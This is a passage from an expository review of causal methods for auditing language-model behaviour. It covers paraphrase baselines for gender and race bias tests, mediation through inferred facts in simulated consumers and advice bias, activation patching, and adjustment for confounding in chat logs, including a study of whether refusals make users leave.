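Here p is the original prompt, p′ the version with the gender swapped, p″ the paraphrase and d the divergence. A paired t-test checks whether the average of Δ is above zero. Pairing removes differences between vignettes, some of which are easier to flip than others. For flip rates, the researchers instead resample the vignettes many times and count how often the swap's flip rate is no longer higher than the paraphrase's.

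The 919 vignettes come from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with four possible answers. Yang and colleagues removed questions where gender was clinically relevant. They tested two models that had learned from the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion:

| Model and measure | Gender swap | Paraphrase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, flip rate | 14.9% | 14.1% | 0.272 |
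| 8B, JSD | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.285 |
| 70B, flip rate | 7.4% | 6.0% | 0.038 |
| 70B, JSD | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The well-known figures of 14.9% and 14.1% are for the smaller model. The larger model changed its answers less often overall, but it responded somewhat more to gender than to rewording. The evidence for this difference is weak, since neither of the larger model's p-values would pass a strict correction for four tests.

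### Earlier findings with a baseline

Yang and colleagues then applied the method to published claims of bias. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) edited the gender and style of medical vignettes, and concluded that these edits influenced models more than they influenced clinicians. The reanalysis used 100 vignettes, two Llama 3.1 models and three yes-or-no questions about whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed resources such as lab tests. The four edits were swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain language ("maybe", "sort of") and adding colourful language ("really", exclamation marks).

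With five measures of change, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for multiple testing, all of them for colourful language in the smaller model. The original findings are weak, but less weak than five out of 120 suggests, because the five measures describe the same answers. There were 24 comparisons, and two of them showed an effect on at least one measure. Some of the other tests also had little chance of finding an effect. The smaller model said that 99 of the 100 patients needed resources, so flip rates on that question could hardly differ.

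Yang and colleagues also compared the answers to each edited prompt with repeated answers to the unchanged prompt. By this standard, 14 of the 24 comparisons showed an effect, including two of the three for gender swaps in the larger model. In those two, swapping the gender changed the answers, but the researchers could not distinguish its effect from that of rewording. They caution that the two checks use different statistics, which may explain part of the disagreement.

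Yang and colleagues also re-examined Q-Pain, a set of 50 vignettes about pain treatment. An earlier study had used it to test GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, and found racial disparities that mostly disadvantaged Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared every pair of eight groups defined by race and gender, and found significant differences in the probability of denying treatment in five of the 28 pairs. In four of those five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. They conclude that the apparent racial bias may largely reflect sensitivity to any change in the text.

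But two effects can both be significant and still differ in size, so the matching results do not rule out a separate effect of race. A follow-up regression compared race with paraphrasing directly and found no significant bias. However, it only compared Black with white men and Asian with white men, and neither pair was among the five with significant differences. The largest gap, between Hispanic and Asian men, was the one without a matching significant paraphrase effect.

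### Equal flip rates, different effects

Flip rates and JSD both ignore direction. Suppose stating a profession and a matched paraphrase each flip 15% of an assistant's decisions:

| | Refusal becomes answer | Answer becomes refusal | Flip rate | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a profession | 10% | 5% | 15% | −5 points |
| Paraphrase | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% | 0 |

Stating a profession lowers the refusal rate by 5 points and the paraphrase leaves it unchanged, but comparing their flip rates would not reveal this difference. The analyst can detect it by checking whether flips in one direction outnumber flips in the other. With 919 prompts, stating the profession would produce about 92 flips from refusal to compliance and 46 from compliance to refusal. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 10,000 times. With 100 prompts, the counts would be ten and five,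 and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance 30% of the time.

This limits what the MedQA result can show about bias. Some of the patients are men and some are women, so the swaps change men to women in some questions and women to men in others. If a model tended to give women less serious diagnoses, some answers would become less serious and others more serious. The flip rate would count both kinds of change together, so it would not show the pattern.

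Yang and colleagues recognise the problem, and recommend a regression when there is reason to expect an effect in one direction. They demonstrate it on Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, by asking two Qwen3 models whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They coded a change of gender from male to female as +1 and the reverse as −1, and used this code to predict the change in the log-odds of "professor", which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "nurse". Across 4,472 biographies, making the person female lowered the log-odds by about 0.5 in both models.

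This half-unit shift in log-odds was a clear gender bias, but the larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases. The log-odds varied between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so a shift of half a unit was usually too small to change a model's prediction. If a model gave "professor" a 50% chance, the same shift would lower it to 38%.

Direction matters most clearly in DiscrimEval, a benchmark that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. In it, a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary, with a 60-year-old white man as the reference. When Yang and colleagues changed the person's race to Black, the log-odds of a "yes" from the larger Llama model rose by an average of 1.00 across 70 scenarios, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 demographic changes they tried had a significantly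 larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

None of those tests measured the direction of the change. If the paraphrases raised the log-odds in some scenarios and lowered them in others, paraphrasing could produce as much change as race without favouring anyone. The researchers explain that their regression fits DiscrimEval less well because each person differs from a single reference instead of being swapped in both directions. They could still have subtracted the paraphrase's shift from the demographic shift in each scenario, keeping the signs, and tested whether the average difference was zero. Without such a test, their result leaves open whether the model favours some groups.

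### Is a paraphrase a fair comparison?

The choice of baseline can change which effects are significant. Uncertain and colourful language both had significant effects in both Llama models when the baseline was the fixed sentence, but only colourful language in the smaller model did when it was the matched paraphrase. The researchers attribute much of this difference to the size of the edits, because the style edits changed far more tokens than the fixed sentence did. Gender edits had no significant effect against either baseline. Yang and colleagues compare choosing a baseline to choosing the control condition in an experiment. They say the paraphrase is only one possible baseline, and that their main point is the need for *some* comparison.

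But two edits that change the same number of tokens can still differ in importance. "Fairly intense" pain may be slightly worse than "somewhat intense" pain, and a doctor could reasonably take that into account, but the researchers had chosen vignettes where gender should not affect the decision. A model that responds correctly to the severity of pain and incorrectly to gender could therefore appear no more sensitive to gender than to wording.

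The problem is worse for large edits. The colourful version of the same vignette required 222 token changes, almost four times the length of the original. The closest paraphrase GPT-5.2 could produce had only 142. That paraphrase adds a statement that the sensation is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and a question about whether to "consider this urgent". These additions could easily affect whether a model recommends a visit.

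Screening paraphrases for similar meaning only partly prevents unintended changes. *PSF-Med* (2026) studied MedGemma 4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, and collected 158 cases where a paraphrase reversed the model's answer even though an automatic measure had rated the two questions nearly identical in meaning. The researchers found an internal feature that was active for formal clinical language and inactive for casual language, and its activation often changed sharply between the two versions. So a paraphrase can preserve the facts and still change the tone, from which a model may infer something about the speaker. This can make the paraphrase a bad baseline for a study of gender, where tone is a nuisance, but not for a study of style that includes tone in the treatment.

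Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their paraphrases may change the meaning, but argue that this makes their tests conservative, because the feature's effect then has to exceed a larger baseline. This is a good defence of the effects they do find, such as the bias in occupations. It is less reassuring for an auditor trying to rule out bias, because too large a baseline makes real effects harder to detect.

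The results may also depend on the models. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked three frontier models to make clinical decisions involving conflicting values. At every level of rewording, paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of decisions on average, while repeating the same question changed 3%. Reversing the ethical meaning changed far more decisions. If wording has less influence on stronger models, a paraphrase baseline should be smaller for them, and the effect of a feature should be easier to see.

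### A non-significant result is not a zero effect

For the smaller model on MedQA, swapping the gender flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. The p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2 to +3 points. The data are compatible with no extra flips, but also with about 30 in the 919 vignettes.

The MedPerturb tests are less precise because they use only 100 vignettes and a stricter threshold for significance. Under the researchers' resampling method, an edit has to flip at least six more answers than the paraphrase to be significant, and six is enough only if the paraphrase flips no answer that the edit leaves unchanged.

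Comparing total amounts of change also makes a feature's own effect look small. Suppose rewording shifts the log-odds of an answer up or down with a standard deviation of 1, and a change of gender adds an independent shift with a standard deviation of 0.5. The gender swap involves both, and independent shifts combine as squares:

$$\sqrt{1^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 1.12$$

The swap therefore moves the answers only 12% more than the paraphrase does, even though gender itself has half as much influence as the wording.

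Yang and colleagues checked in several ways that their method can detect real effects. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller Llama model and 96% for the larger one, far more than for paraphrases. Raising the patient's age by one year had almost no effect. In simulations with effects of known size, JSD detected moderate effects much more often than flip rates did. The simulations are better evidence of whether the method can detect the smaller effects that matter in studies of bias, because the gender question tests only a very large effect.

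The paper says its null results mean that a feature's effect is indistinguishable from the baseline, not that it is necessarily absent. It is less careful elsewhere, calling the MedPerturb results "strong evidence" that earlier gender effects reflected general sensitivity to prompts. To support that claim, the researchers would need to set a threshold for a negligible effect in advance, then show that the whole confidence interval lies below that threshold.

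The same tools could estimate the effect of gender more directly. A researcher could write ten paraphrases of each vignette, make a male and a female version of each paraphrase, and average the signed differences between the two versions. Variation in the rest of the wording would then tend to cancel out. Expressing gender differently in different paraphrases would also show whether the effect depends on the particular words. A confidence interval for the average effect over those wordings would show how large a bias the data can rule out.

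## What else does the model infer from a feature it is given?

An edit that changes only one stated fact can also affect the answer through other facts that the model infers from it. If a user of the hypothetical assistant mentions that she is a nurse, the assistant may infer that her question about a sedative concerns a patient, whereas if she mentions no profession, it may infer that she plans to take the sedative herself.

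Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, study this problem in simulated market research, where a language model stands in for human customers. They chose a popular product, such as Coca-Cola or Tylenol, from each of 40 grocery categories and set 11 prices for it, from zero to twice the regular price. In each run, GPT-4o mini played a customer who saw the product at one of these prices and decided whether to buy it, with 50 runs per price. For comparison, 991 Americans answered the same question about all 40 products, with each product shown at a random price.

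Among the human respondents, demand fell as the price rose. The model's demand curve was an inverted U, with its simulated customers buying most often at moderate prices. The curve kept this shape when the researchers left out the price of zero, which is probably rare in the training data.

In separate prompts, Gui and Toubia asked GPT-4o mini to fill in details of the shopping trip. When the stated price was higher, the model also gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing brand, and a later expiry date. These patterns are realistic, since shops mark down food that is about to expire. They could also explain the odd demand curve, because a customer who assumes that cheap milk is nearly out of date might not buy it. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the model may give an expiry date when asked for one even if expiry dates had no effect on its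 purchase decisions.

### Is this confounding?

Gui and Toubia describe the problem as unmeasured confounding. Whether that is right depends on the estimand, which is easier to see in a causal graph, where each variable is a point and each causal influence is an arrow.

In a real market, the competitor's price affects the product's price, because shops watch each other, and it also affects the customer's decision. The competitor's price is therefore a confounder. If a researcher sets the product's price at random, the competitor's price no longer affects it.

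The researcher also sets the price in the simulation, so no arrow points into it there either. But an arrow now runs from the stated price to the competitor's price that the model assumes, and another runs from that assumed price to the decision, which makes the assumed price a mediator.

If the goal is to estimate the effect of the prompt's text on this model, there is no confounding. The prompts differ only in price, so the difference in purchase rates is the total effect of changing the price, including any effect through the model's assumptions. The inverted U correctly describes how GPT-4o mini responds to these prompts.

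If the estimand is the effect of price with all else equal, the same numbers are biased, because other things change with the price in the scenario the model imagines. They are also a poor guide to how people would respond. Human respondents have to imagine some of the shopping trip too, but what they paid last time doesn't depend on which price the survey shows them.

The word "confounding" is natural here because, in the simulated story, the price the customer last paid comes before today's price, so it is a background fact that an experiment should hold constant. But the model infers the last price after reading today's, so in the computation it is an effect of the treatment.

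In the experiment on hotel recommendations, the AMCE of price also includes the effect of anything the models inferred about the rooms from their price. A hotel manager who wants to know how a price change would affect the models' recommendations should include that effect, while an economist who wants to know how much weight the models give to money itself should exclude it.

### Saying more in the prompt

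One remedy is to state the missing facts. Gui and Toubia found that giving each simulated customer demographic details such as age, income and occupation improved the demand curve but didn't fully correct it. For Coca-Cola, they also stated the price of a competing brand, $8.26. The simulated customers then bought Coca-Cola at or below that price and refused it above. Real demand doesn't collapse at a single price, because many shoppers never check the alternative. Stating the competitor's price stopped the model from inferring it, but also gave that price far more influence than it would have in a shop.

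In another test, the researchers described real survey participants to the model in increasing detail and compared its predictions with the participants' answers. With 14 demographic variables, the predicted purchase rates were wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money reduced the error to 9.7 points. Adding further traits, such as risk aversion, numeracy and attitudes to the environment, raised the error again, to 19.3 points with all 30 variables.

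Gui and Toubia suggest that the model gave too much weight to traits that people ignore when they shop. But they added the traits in one fixed order, so a few particular traits could have caused the problem, rather than the amount of detail. Risk aversion alone raised the error by about 4 points.

### Telling the model about the experiment

The other remedy starts from the argument that the original prompt is ambiguous. It could be asking what a customer would do if a researcher *set* the price to $4, or what a customer would do on a day when the price *happened* to be $4. In a real market these questions have different answers, which the notation for interventions writes as

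$$P(Y \mid do(D = 4)) \neq P(Y \mid D = 4)$$

where D is the price and Y the purchase. Since both questions lead to the same prompt, even a perfect model must get at least one of them wrong. This proof is correct, but it does not show which question a model will answer. Gui and Toubia expect the second, because most training data describe prices that nobody randomised.

They therefore told the model that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer did not know this. The change reduced the error in every GPT model they tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the error fell from 53.2 to 39.7 points, which is still far too large for a useful forecast.

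Training the model further on the human survey made a much bigger difference. When Gui and Toubia tested it on product types left out of this training, the error was 13.4 points if neither the training prompts nor the test prompts explained the design, and 11.3 if both did. The explanation mattered more when the training data also included Amazon purchase records, which contain no cases of a customer deciding not to buy. The error was 23.3 points without the explanation and 12.0 with it.

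Researchers usually keep human participants unaware of an experiment's design so that they don't adjust their answers to fit its apparent purpose. A model told that the price is random might similarly produce the demand curve of an economics textbook. The new prompt also changed the model's role from "a customer" to "an expert in predicting customer behavior". Some of the improvement may come from the new role, which the researchers could check by changing the role alone.

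### Total, direct and indirect effects

Instead of trying to prevent the model's inferences, a researcher can measure how much of an effect passes through them. Let M be 1 if the invented assistant assumes that the sedative is for a patient, and 0 if it assumes that the user will take it. For high-risk questions, suppose the following:

| | How often it assumes a patient | Refusal rate if it assumes the user | Refusal rate if it assumes a patient |
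|---|---|---|---|
| No profession stated | 20% | 65% | 40% |
| Profession stated | 60% | 70% | 20% |

With these numbers, the overall refusal rates are still 60% without a profession and 40% with one. The model refuses a nurse who seems to be asking for herself slightly more often than it refuses other users, perhaps because she has access to sedatives.

Now write α(a, a′) for the refusal rate when the stated profession is set to *a*, but the assistant makes its assumption as often as it would under *a′*:

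$$\alpha(a,a') = \sum_m E[Y \mid A = a, M = m]\,P(M = m \mid A = a')$$

The *total effect* of stating a profession is α(1,1) − α(0,0) = 40 − 60 = −20 points. A *direct effect* is the change in the refusal rate when only the profession changes, and an *indirect effect* is the change when only the assumption does. If the profession changes first, the refusal rate stays at 60%, because α(1,0) is also 60%. The change in assumption then lowers it to 40%, so the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is −20 points. If the assumption changes first, the rate falls to 50%, and the change in profession then lowers it to 40%, so each effect is −10 points. Averaging over the two orders, as the Shapley value does, gives a direct effect of −5 points and an indirect effect of −15.

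A researcher could also state in the prompt whom the sedative is for. Mentioning a profession then raises refusals by 5 points if the sedative is for the user and lowers them by 20 points if it is for a patient. These are *controlled direct effects*. If the two cases are equally common, their average is −7.5 points, but the other −12.5 points of the total effect are not necessarily indirect.

That subtraction can produce an indirect effect where there is none. Suppose that stating a profession did not change the assistant's assumption, so that it assumed the sedative was for a patient 20% of the time either way. The indirect and total effects would both be zero. But the average controlled effect would still be −7.5 points, so the subtraction would give an indirect effect of +7.5 points. The error arises because the effect of the profession depends on whom the sedative is for.

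### An extra experiment

*Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues, 2026) proposes a better way to separate the effect of a feature itself from the effect of what respondents infer from it, though its respondents are people rather than models. For example, ballots in many American city elections do not show the candidates' parties, so voters who seem to respond to a candidate's race may be responding to the party they infer from it.

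The researchers divided about 4,500 online respondents at random between three experiments, all with invented candidates for mayor whose race, gender, age, occupation and political experience varied:

- One group chose between candidates whose party was also shown and randomised.
- A separate group saw candidates without a party and guessed which party each belonged to.
- A third group chose between candidates without a party.

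The new guessing task supplies P(M | A), the link between race and assumed party. The group that saw the party supplies E[Y | A, M], and the formula for α combines the two. A separate group makes the guesses so that the question about party cannot influence anyone's vote.

Respondents guessed that 70% of the Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 30% of the white ones. Race had a strong indirect effect through inferred party, and this effect helped Black candidates among Democratic respondents and hurt them among Republican ones. The direct effects of race were much smaller. The effect of political experience was almost entirely direct.

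Aklin and colleagues predicted an indirect effect of political experience because an earlier study had found that the effect of experience changed when the ballot showed the candidates' parties. The prediction failed because the effect of experience can depend on a candidate's party even if voters infer little about party from experience. Inferring an indirect effect from such a change is the same mistake as subtracting the controlled effects of a stated profession.

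#### Two assumptions

Combining the experiments requires two assumptions in addition to randomisation. The first, *principal ignorability*, is that respondents who infer party from race in different ways would not otherwise vote differently, once the analysis has adjusted for their measured characteristics. The second, which Aklin and colleagues call the *manipulation exclusion restriction*, is that telling respondents a candidate's party has the same effect as letting them infer it.

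The third experiment partly tests both assumptions, because if they hold, the formula should reproduce the choices of respondents who saw no party. Many results matched, but some did not. Among Democratic respondents, the formula predicted too little support for white candidates and too much for Black candidates, so it probably overstated the indirect effect of race. A correction based on these mismatches made the indirect effects of race smaller, but most were still significant.

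Principal ignorability should be less of a problem with a language model. Aklin and colleagues outline a version of their method that does not need this assumption, in which each respondent takes part in all the experiments and no task affects the next. These conditions are hard to meet with people but easy to meet with a frozen model.

The manipulation exclusion restriction may be harder to satisfy. Stating a competitor's price turned the simulated demand curve for Coca-Cola into a single sharp drop, which suggests that stating a fact can affect a model very differently from letting the model infer it. Researchers applying this method to a model should therefore always include the experiment that leaves the mediator out.

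### Assumed wealth in financial advice

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) records the model's assumptions together with its advice. GPT-4o gave financial advice to 31,734 invented Indians and estimated each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following it. The prompts never stated these amounts. In the part of the study that varied gender without mentioning caste or district, GPT-4o estimated that men had an average of 264,700 rupees in total before the advice and that otherwise identical women had 165,400. This gap of 60.1% is the study's main result.

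The medians are much closer, at 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women, a gap of 8%. A few very large estimates therefore account for most of the difference in averages. Many of these must be for older people, because average assumed wealth was about 699,000 rupees at age 70 and 14,000 at age 25.

Age also confounds the study's other main result. The average gap before the advice was 60.1% when the prompts named no district and 2.5% when they named one of 777 districts. Mahajan concludes that without geographical information, the model relies more heavily on gender. But according to the paper's tables, everyone in the district prompts was 25, while the other prompts covered ages 18 to 70. Among 25-year-olds, the median gap before the advice was zero even without a district, and the median gap after it was 5,000 rupees without a district and 10,000 with one. The comparison therefore gives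 no good reason to think that naming a district reduced the gap.

The model also fills in a caste when the prompt gives none. Members of the Scheduled Castes started with 87,500 rupees less on average than people in the General category, who belong to none of the groups that India officially classes as disadvantaged. People whose caste the prompt did not mention started with about the same amount as the General category. Leaving a feature out of a prompt therefore does not give a neutral baseline, because the model may assume a particular value for it.

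The estimates may be reasonable as predictions, because Indian men do own more than women on average. It is harder to tell whether the model would give a man and a woman different advice if it were told that they had the same amount of money. After the advice, the average gap was 123,300 rupees, but 99,300 of this was already in the starting estimates. Men gained more in rupees, while women gained more relative to their assumed starting point (59% compared with 46%).

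According to a model that graded the advice, men more often received suggestions about investing and starting a business, and women about cautious saving and community support. This could be a direct effect of gender, or the model giving the advice could be cautious with anyone it assumes to be poor. A researcher could tell these apart by stating the same wealth and income for men and women. Even if the gap then disappeared, women who do not state their finances would still get advice based on a lower estimate of their wealth and income.

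### A diagnosis and a trait

Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, tested whether models treat autistic users as if they fit common stereotypes. For each of 12 stereotypes, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance, they collected 120 everyday dilemmas with two options. For example, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or go home. Six models answered each dilemma with and without the user mentioning being autistic. The models also answered when the user claimed the stereotyped trait ("I have poor social skills") and when the user claimed its opposite. This produced 345,000 answers.

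Mentioning autism made the advice more cautious, particularly about social events, confrontations, new experiences and dating. The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which advised declining social invitations 15.5% of the time without the diagnosis and about 74% with it. The diagnosis significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and the stereotyped trait changed it in 64.

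If the models inferred the trait from the diagnosis, the diagnosis should have mattered most in the dilemmas where the trait mattered most. This was true in some cases. In dilemmas about social invitations, for example, the correlation between the two effects was 0.55 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. But each model's average correlation over all the stereotypes was only between 0.01 and 0.33. Wohn and colleagues conclude that stereotypes alone do not explain many of the changes.

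The low correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Each model answered each dilemma only ten times per condition, so the estimated effects contain a lot of random error, which pushes correlations towards zero. Also, the trait is compared with its opposite, while the diagnosis is compared with no mention of a diagnosis. If a model already assumes that a tired user is introverted, mentioning autism may change little even though the model associates autism with introversion. However, the formula for both effects ignores their direction, so effects in opposite directions could still be positively correlated.

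A researcher could get a clearer answer by combining the two statements, so that the user says "I'm autistic and I love parties", and comparing the advice with that for a user who says only "I love parties". Any remaining difference would be a controlled direct effect of the diagnosis, which an assumption about introversion could not explain. The researcher could also ask the models, in separate conversations, how introverted the user is likely to be, which would supply the link that Aklin and colleagues get from their guessing task.

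Wohn and colleagues also interviewed 11 autistic adults about the advice. Some found the caution supportive, while others found it condescending. Several suggested that users describe their traits or needs instead of just naming the diagnosis. This gives the model less to infer, but the trait might then dominate the advice, as the competitor's stated price dominated the decision about Coca-Cola.

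### Changing the assumption inside the model

All these methods use text to set or measure an assumption, and that text may change how the model uses the assumption. A researcher with access to the model's internal computations can avoid adding text. As a model processes a prompt, it produces many intermediate numbers called *activations*. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs the model on one prompt but replaces some of its activations with those it produced on another prompt.

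For the invented assistant, a researcher could send a high-risk question that states a profession, and replace the activations that represent whom the sedative is for with those from the same question without a profession. Over many questions, this would estimate α(1,0), the refusal rate when the prompt states a profession but the assistant assumes what it would have assumed without one. Researchers cannot observe this quantity directly in any single experiment on people. In the example, the refusal rate would rise from 40% to 60%, which would show that the profession lowers refusals only by changing the assumption about whom the sedative is for.

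The accuracy of the estimate depends on which activations are replaced. If they also carry information about the user's tone or expertise, the result will include those effects too. If the model represents the assumption in several places, replacing it in only one may change nothing. Finding an activation that changes when a profession is added is not enough, because that activation may have no influence on the answer.

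Outside researchers cannot use this method on GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released its weights. But three of the six models in the autism study, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3 235B, have public weights. A researcher could find the activations in these models that change when a user claims to be introverted, reset them in prompts that mention autism, and see whether the models still advise staying at home.

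## When can records of real use show what caused a behaviour?

Users of a real assistant decide for themselves whether to mention a profession, and those who do may ask different questions. In the earlier example, half of the invented assistant's users state a profession, and 80% of their questions are high-risk, compared with 20% of other users' questions. The assistant refuses 33% of questions from users who state a profession and 16% of questions from the rest, so a developer who looked only at the logs would conclude that stating a profession raises the refusal rate by 17 percentage points.

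The 17-point difference is the sum of an effect and a bias. Stating a profession lowers refusals by 20 points on the high-risk 80% of these users' questions, which lowers the group's overall refusal rate by 16 points. But even if nobody stated a profession, this group would have a higher refusal rate than the other users, because its share of high-risk questions is 60 points higher and the assistant refuses such questions 55 points more often than low-risk ones. This adds 0.6 × 55 = 33 points, and −16 + 33 = 17.

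A developer who still runs the same model can avoid the problem by deleting the profession from the logged prompts and sending them again. But the model may no longer be available, or the outcome may be something the user did next. The feature may also be hard to edit, like a long conversation history, which the Princeton researchers could switch off only because ChatGPT has a memory setting. In these cases the analyst has to work with the records.

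### Comparing prompts of the same risk

The usual remedy is to compare prompts with the same risk and then average the results. The four assumptions justify this in three steps. The average potential outcome is, first of all, an average over the levels of the measured features X:

$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_x E[Y(a) \mid X = x]\,P(X = x)$$

If there is no unmeasured confounding, users who state a profession and users who don't have the same potential outcomes on average once the risk is fixed. The analyst can therefore look only at the cases that received treatment *a*:

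$$E[Y(a)] = \sum_x E[Y(a) \mid A = a, X = x]\,P(X = x)$$

By consistency, Y(a) equals the logged outcome Y in those cases, so Y can replace it, which gives the adjustment formula used earlier. Positivity guarantees that every *x* has cases to average. Half of all questions are high-risk, so the formula again gives 22.5% with a profession and 32.5% without one, a difference of −10 points.

This is the average effect over all users. The *average effect on the treated* covers only the users who stated a profession, and is −16 points because they ask more high-risk questions. For the other users, the average effect would be −4 points. All three figures are correct, so a study has to specify which one it estimates.

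### Weighting by the probability of treatment

An alternative is to give each prompt a weight. The *propensity score*, e(x), is the probability that a case with features *x* receives the treatment. Here it is 80% for high-risk questions and 20% for low-risk ones. Dividing each outcome by the probability of the treatment that the case received gives

$$E[Y(1)] = E\left[\frac{A\,Y}{e(X)}\right], \qquad E[Y(0)] = E\left[\frac{(1-A)\,Y}{1-e(X)}\right]$$

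Of 1,000 logged prompts, 400 are high-risk questions with a profession, and the assistant refuses 160 of them. Another 100 are low-risk questions with a profession, and it refuses 5. A profession comes with 80% of high-risk questions and 20% of low-risk ones, so the weighted count of refusals is 160/0.8 + 5/0.2 = 225 out of 1,000, or 22.5% again. Each low-risk question with a profession counts five times because it also stands in for four without one.

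With only two levels of risk, an analyst can read the refusal rates and propensities straight from the logs. With thousands of features, both have to come from statistical models, which may be wrong. The *doubly robust* estimator uses both models. If m̂₁ and m̂₀ are the predicted refusal rates with and without a profession, and ê is the estimated propensity, then the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[\hat{m}_1(X_i) - \hat{m}_0(X_i) + \frac{A_i\,(Y_i - \hat{m}_1(X_i))}{\hat{e}(X_i)} - \frac{(1-A_i)(Y_i - \hat{m}_0(X_i))}{1-\hat{e}(X_i)}\right]$$

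The first two terms are the effect that the outcome model predicts. The other two correct it using the model's errors on the actual cases. Suppose a careless analyst ignores risk and predicts a refusal rate of 33% for every prompt with a profession, or ignores it in the propensities and sets them all to 50%. The estimated refusal rate if everyone stated a profession would be:

| | Correct propensities | 50% for every prompt |
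|---|---|---|
| **Correct refusal rates** | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| **33% for every prompt** | 22.5% | 33% |

The estimate is biased only when both models are wrong. The bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it is very small when both errors are small.

*Double machine learning* builds on this property to allow flexible models such as neural networks. A flexible model can memorise the cases it learned from, which makes its errors on them look too small. To avoid this, analysts use *cross-fitting*: they split the logs into, say, five parts, and predict each part with models trained on the other four. Frauen and colleagues describe the simplest version, in which one model predicts the outcome, another predicts the treatment, and the analyst estimates the effect from what neither could predict:

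$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i (A_i - \hat{e}(X_i))(Y_i - \hat{m}(X_i))}{\sum_i (A_i - \hat{e}(X_i))^2}$$

Here m̂ is the refusal rate predicted from the features alone, without knowing whether the user stated a profession. For the invented assistant this gives −10 points, but only because whether a user states a profession is equally hard to predict at both levels of risk. In general, this version gives more weight to the kinds of prompt where this is harder to predict, so its result can differ from the average effect.

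None of these methods protects against a confounder that the analyst didn't measure. They only reduce the damage from modelling the measured ones badly.

### What the analyst has to measure

The router that Frauen and colleagues describe makes the larger model look worse by sending it the harder queries. The logs record the outcome of only the model that the router picked, as *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) points out, so they contain no direct evidence of how the smaller model would have done on the same queries. *Causal LLM Routing* trains a new router on such logs by first estimating the missing outcomes.

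To adjust for difficulty, the analyst needs data on everything that influenced both the choice of model and the result. Frauen and colleagues call it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context are enough. For an automatic router, the answer depends largely on what the developer recorded. If the router reads only the prompt and the developer saves the difficulty score it computed, adjusting for that score removes the confounding, because nothing else affected the choice. Confounding can return if the router also responds to something missing from the logs, such as server load, which affects both the choice of model and the speed of the reply. It can also return if users pick the model themselves for reasons the logs don't record.

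A fixed rule creates a different problem. If it sends every query above a certain score to the larger model, the logs contain no hard queries answered by the smaller one. The developer could solve both problems by sending a small share of queries to a randomly chosen model and recording the probability of each choice.

Records of coding agents show how much a single feature can matter. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) grouped pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) by type of task. Projects accepted 84.0% of the agents' routine chores but only 55.4% of their performance improvements. This 29-point gap was larger than the differences between agents within most types of task. An agent that mainly writes documentation could therefore have a higher overall acceptance rate than a better agent that mainly adds features. Grouping by task corrects for this, but not for differences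 within a type, such as some projects being more demanding than others.

The analyst should probably not adjust for the number of reviews, which the same records also contain. GitHub Copilot's pull requests averaged 4.94 reviews and 68.0% were accepted, while OpenAI Codex's averaged 1.39 and 77.9% were accepted. The reviews come after the agent has written the code, so poor code may be the reason for many of them. If so, comparing only pull requests with equal numbers of reviews would hide part of the difference in quality.

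*What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) examined whether users write richer replies after a chatbot shows curiosity. It matched chatbot responses on model family, broad topic, how much the user had already written and how many questions the user had already asked. It also matched on the total length of the conversation. If a curious question keeps the user talking, that length is partly a result of the question, and matching on it would remove some of the effect. The paper does not claim to have established causation, and says that unobserved confounding remains possible.

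### Do users leave after a refusal?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, applied the doubly robust estimator to real chat logs, with refusal as the treatment and whether the user sends another message as the outcome. A simple comparison would be misleading because users who try to get round a model's safety rules receive more refusals and may also be more persistent.

The conversations came from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Kireyev kept those whose first message showed at least a slight sign of risk according to OpenAI's moderation software. The adjustment used each message's moderation score and its *embedding*, a list of 1,024 numbers that a language model computes to represent the content of a text.

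The argument for treating the adjusted difference as an effect is that the models' responses are partly random, so the same model may refuse a request from one user and answer an almost identical request from another. The largest sets of conversations contained hundreds of such pairs. In some of them the prompts were exactly the same, so only chance determined which user was refused.

Kireyev analysed 15 models in 19 combinations of model and collection, and 13 of these combinations had enough data for the main results. In seven of the 13, a refusal significantly lowered the chance of another message. The drop ranged from 2.9 percentage points for GPT-4o to 17.4 for the original GPT-4 of March 2023.

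The other six showed no significant effect, but not all of these results are evidence that refusals are harmless. For GPT-4.1-mini, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.7 to +0.3 points, which rules out all but a very small loss. For GPT-3.5-turbo, it ran from −5.9 to +22.2, which rules out very little. Kireyev attributes that model's positive estimate of +8.2 points to users who tried the refused request again, so another message does not necessarily mean the user was satisfied.

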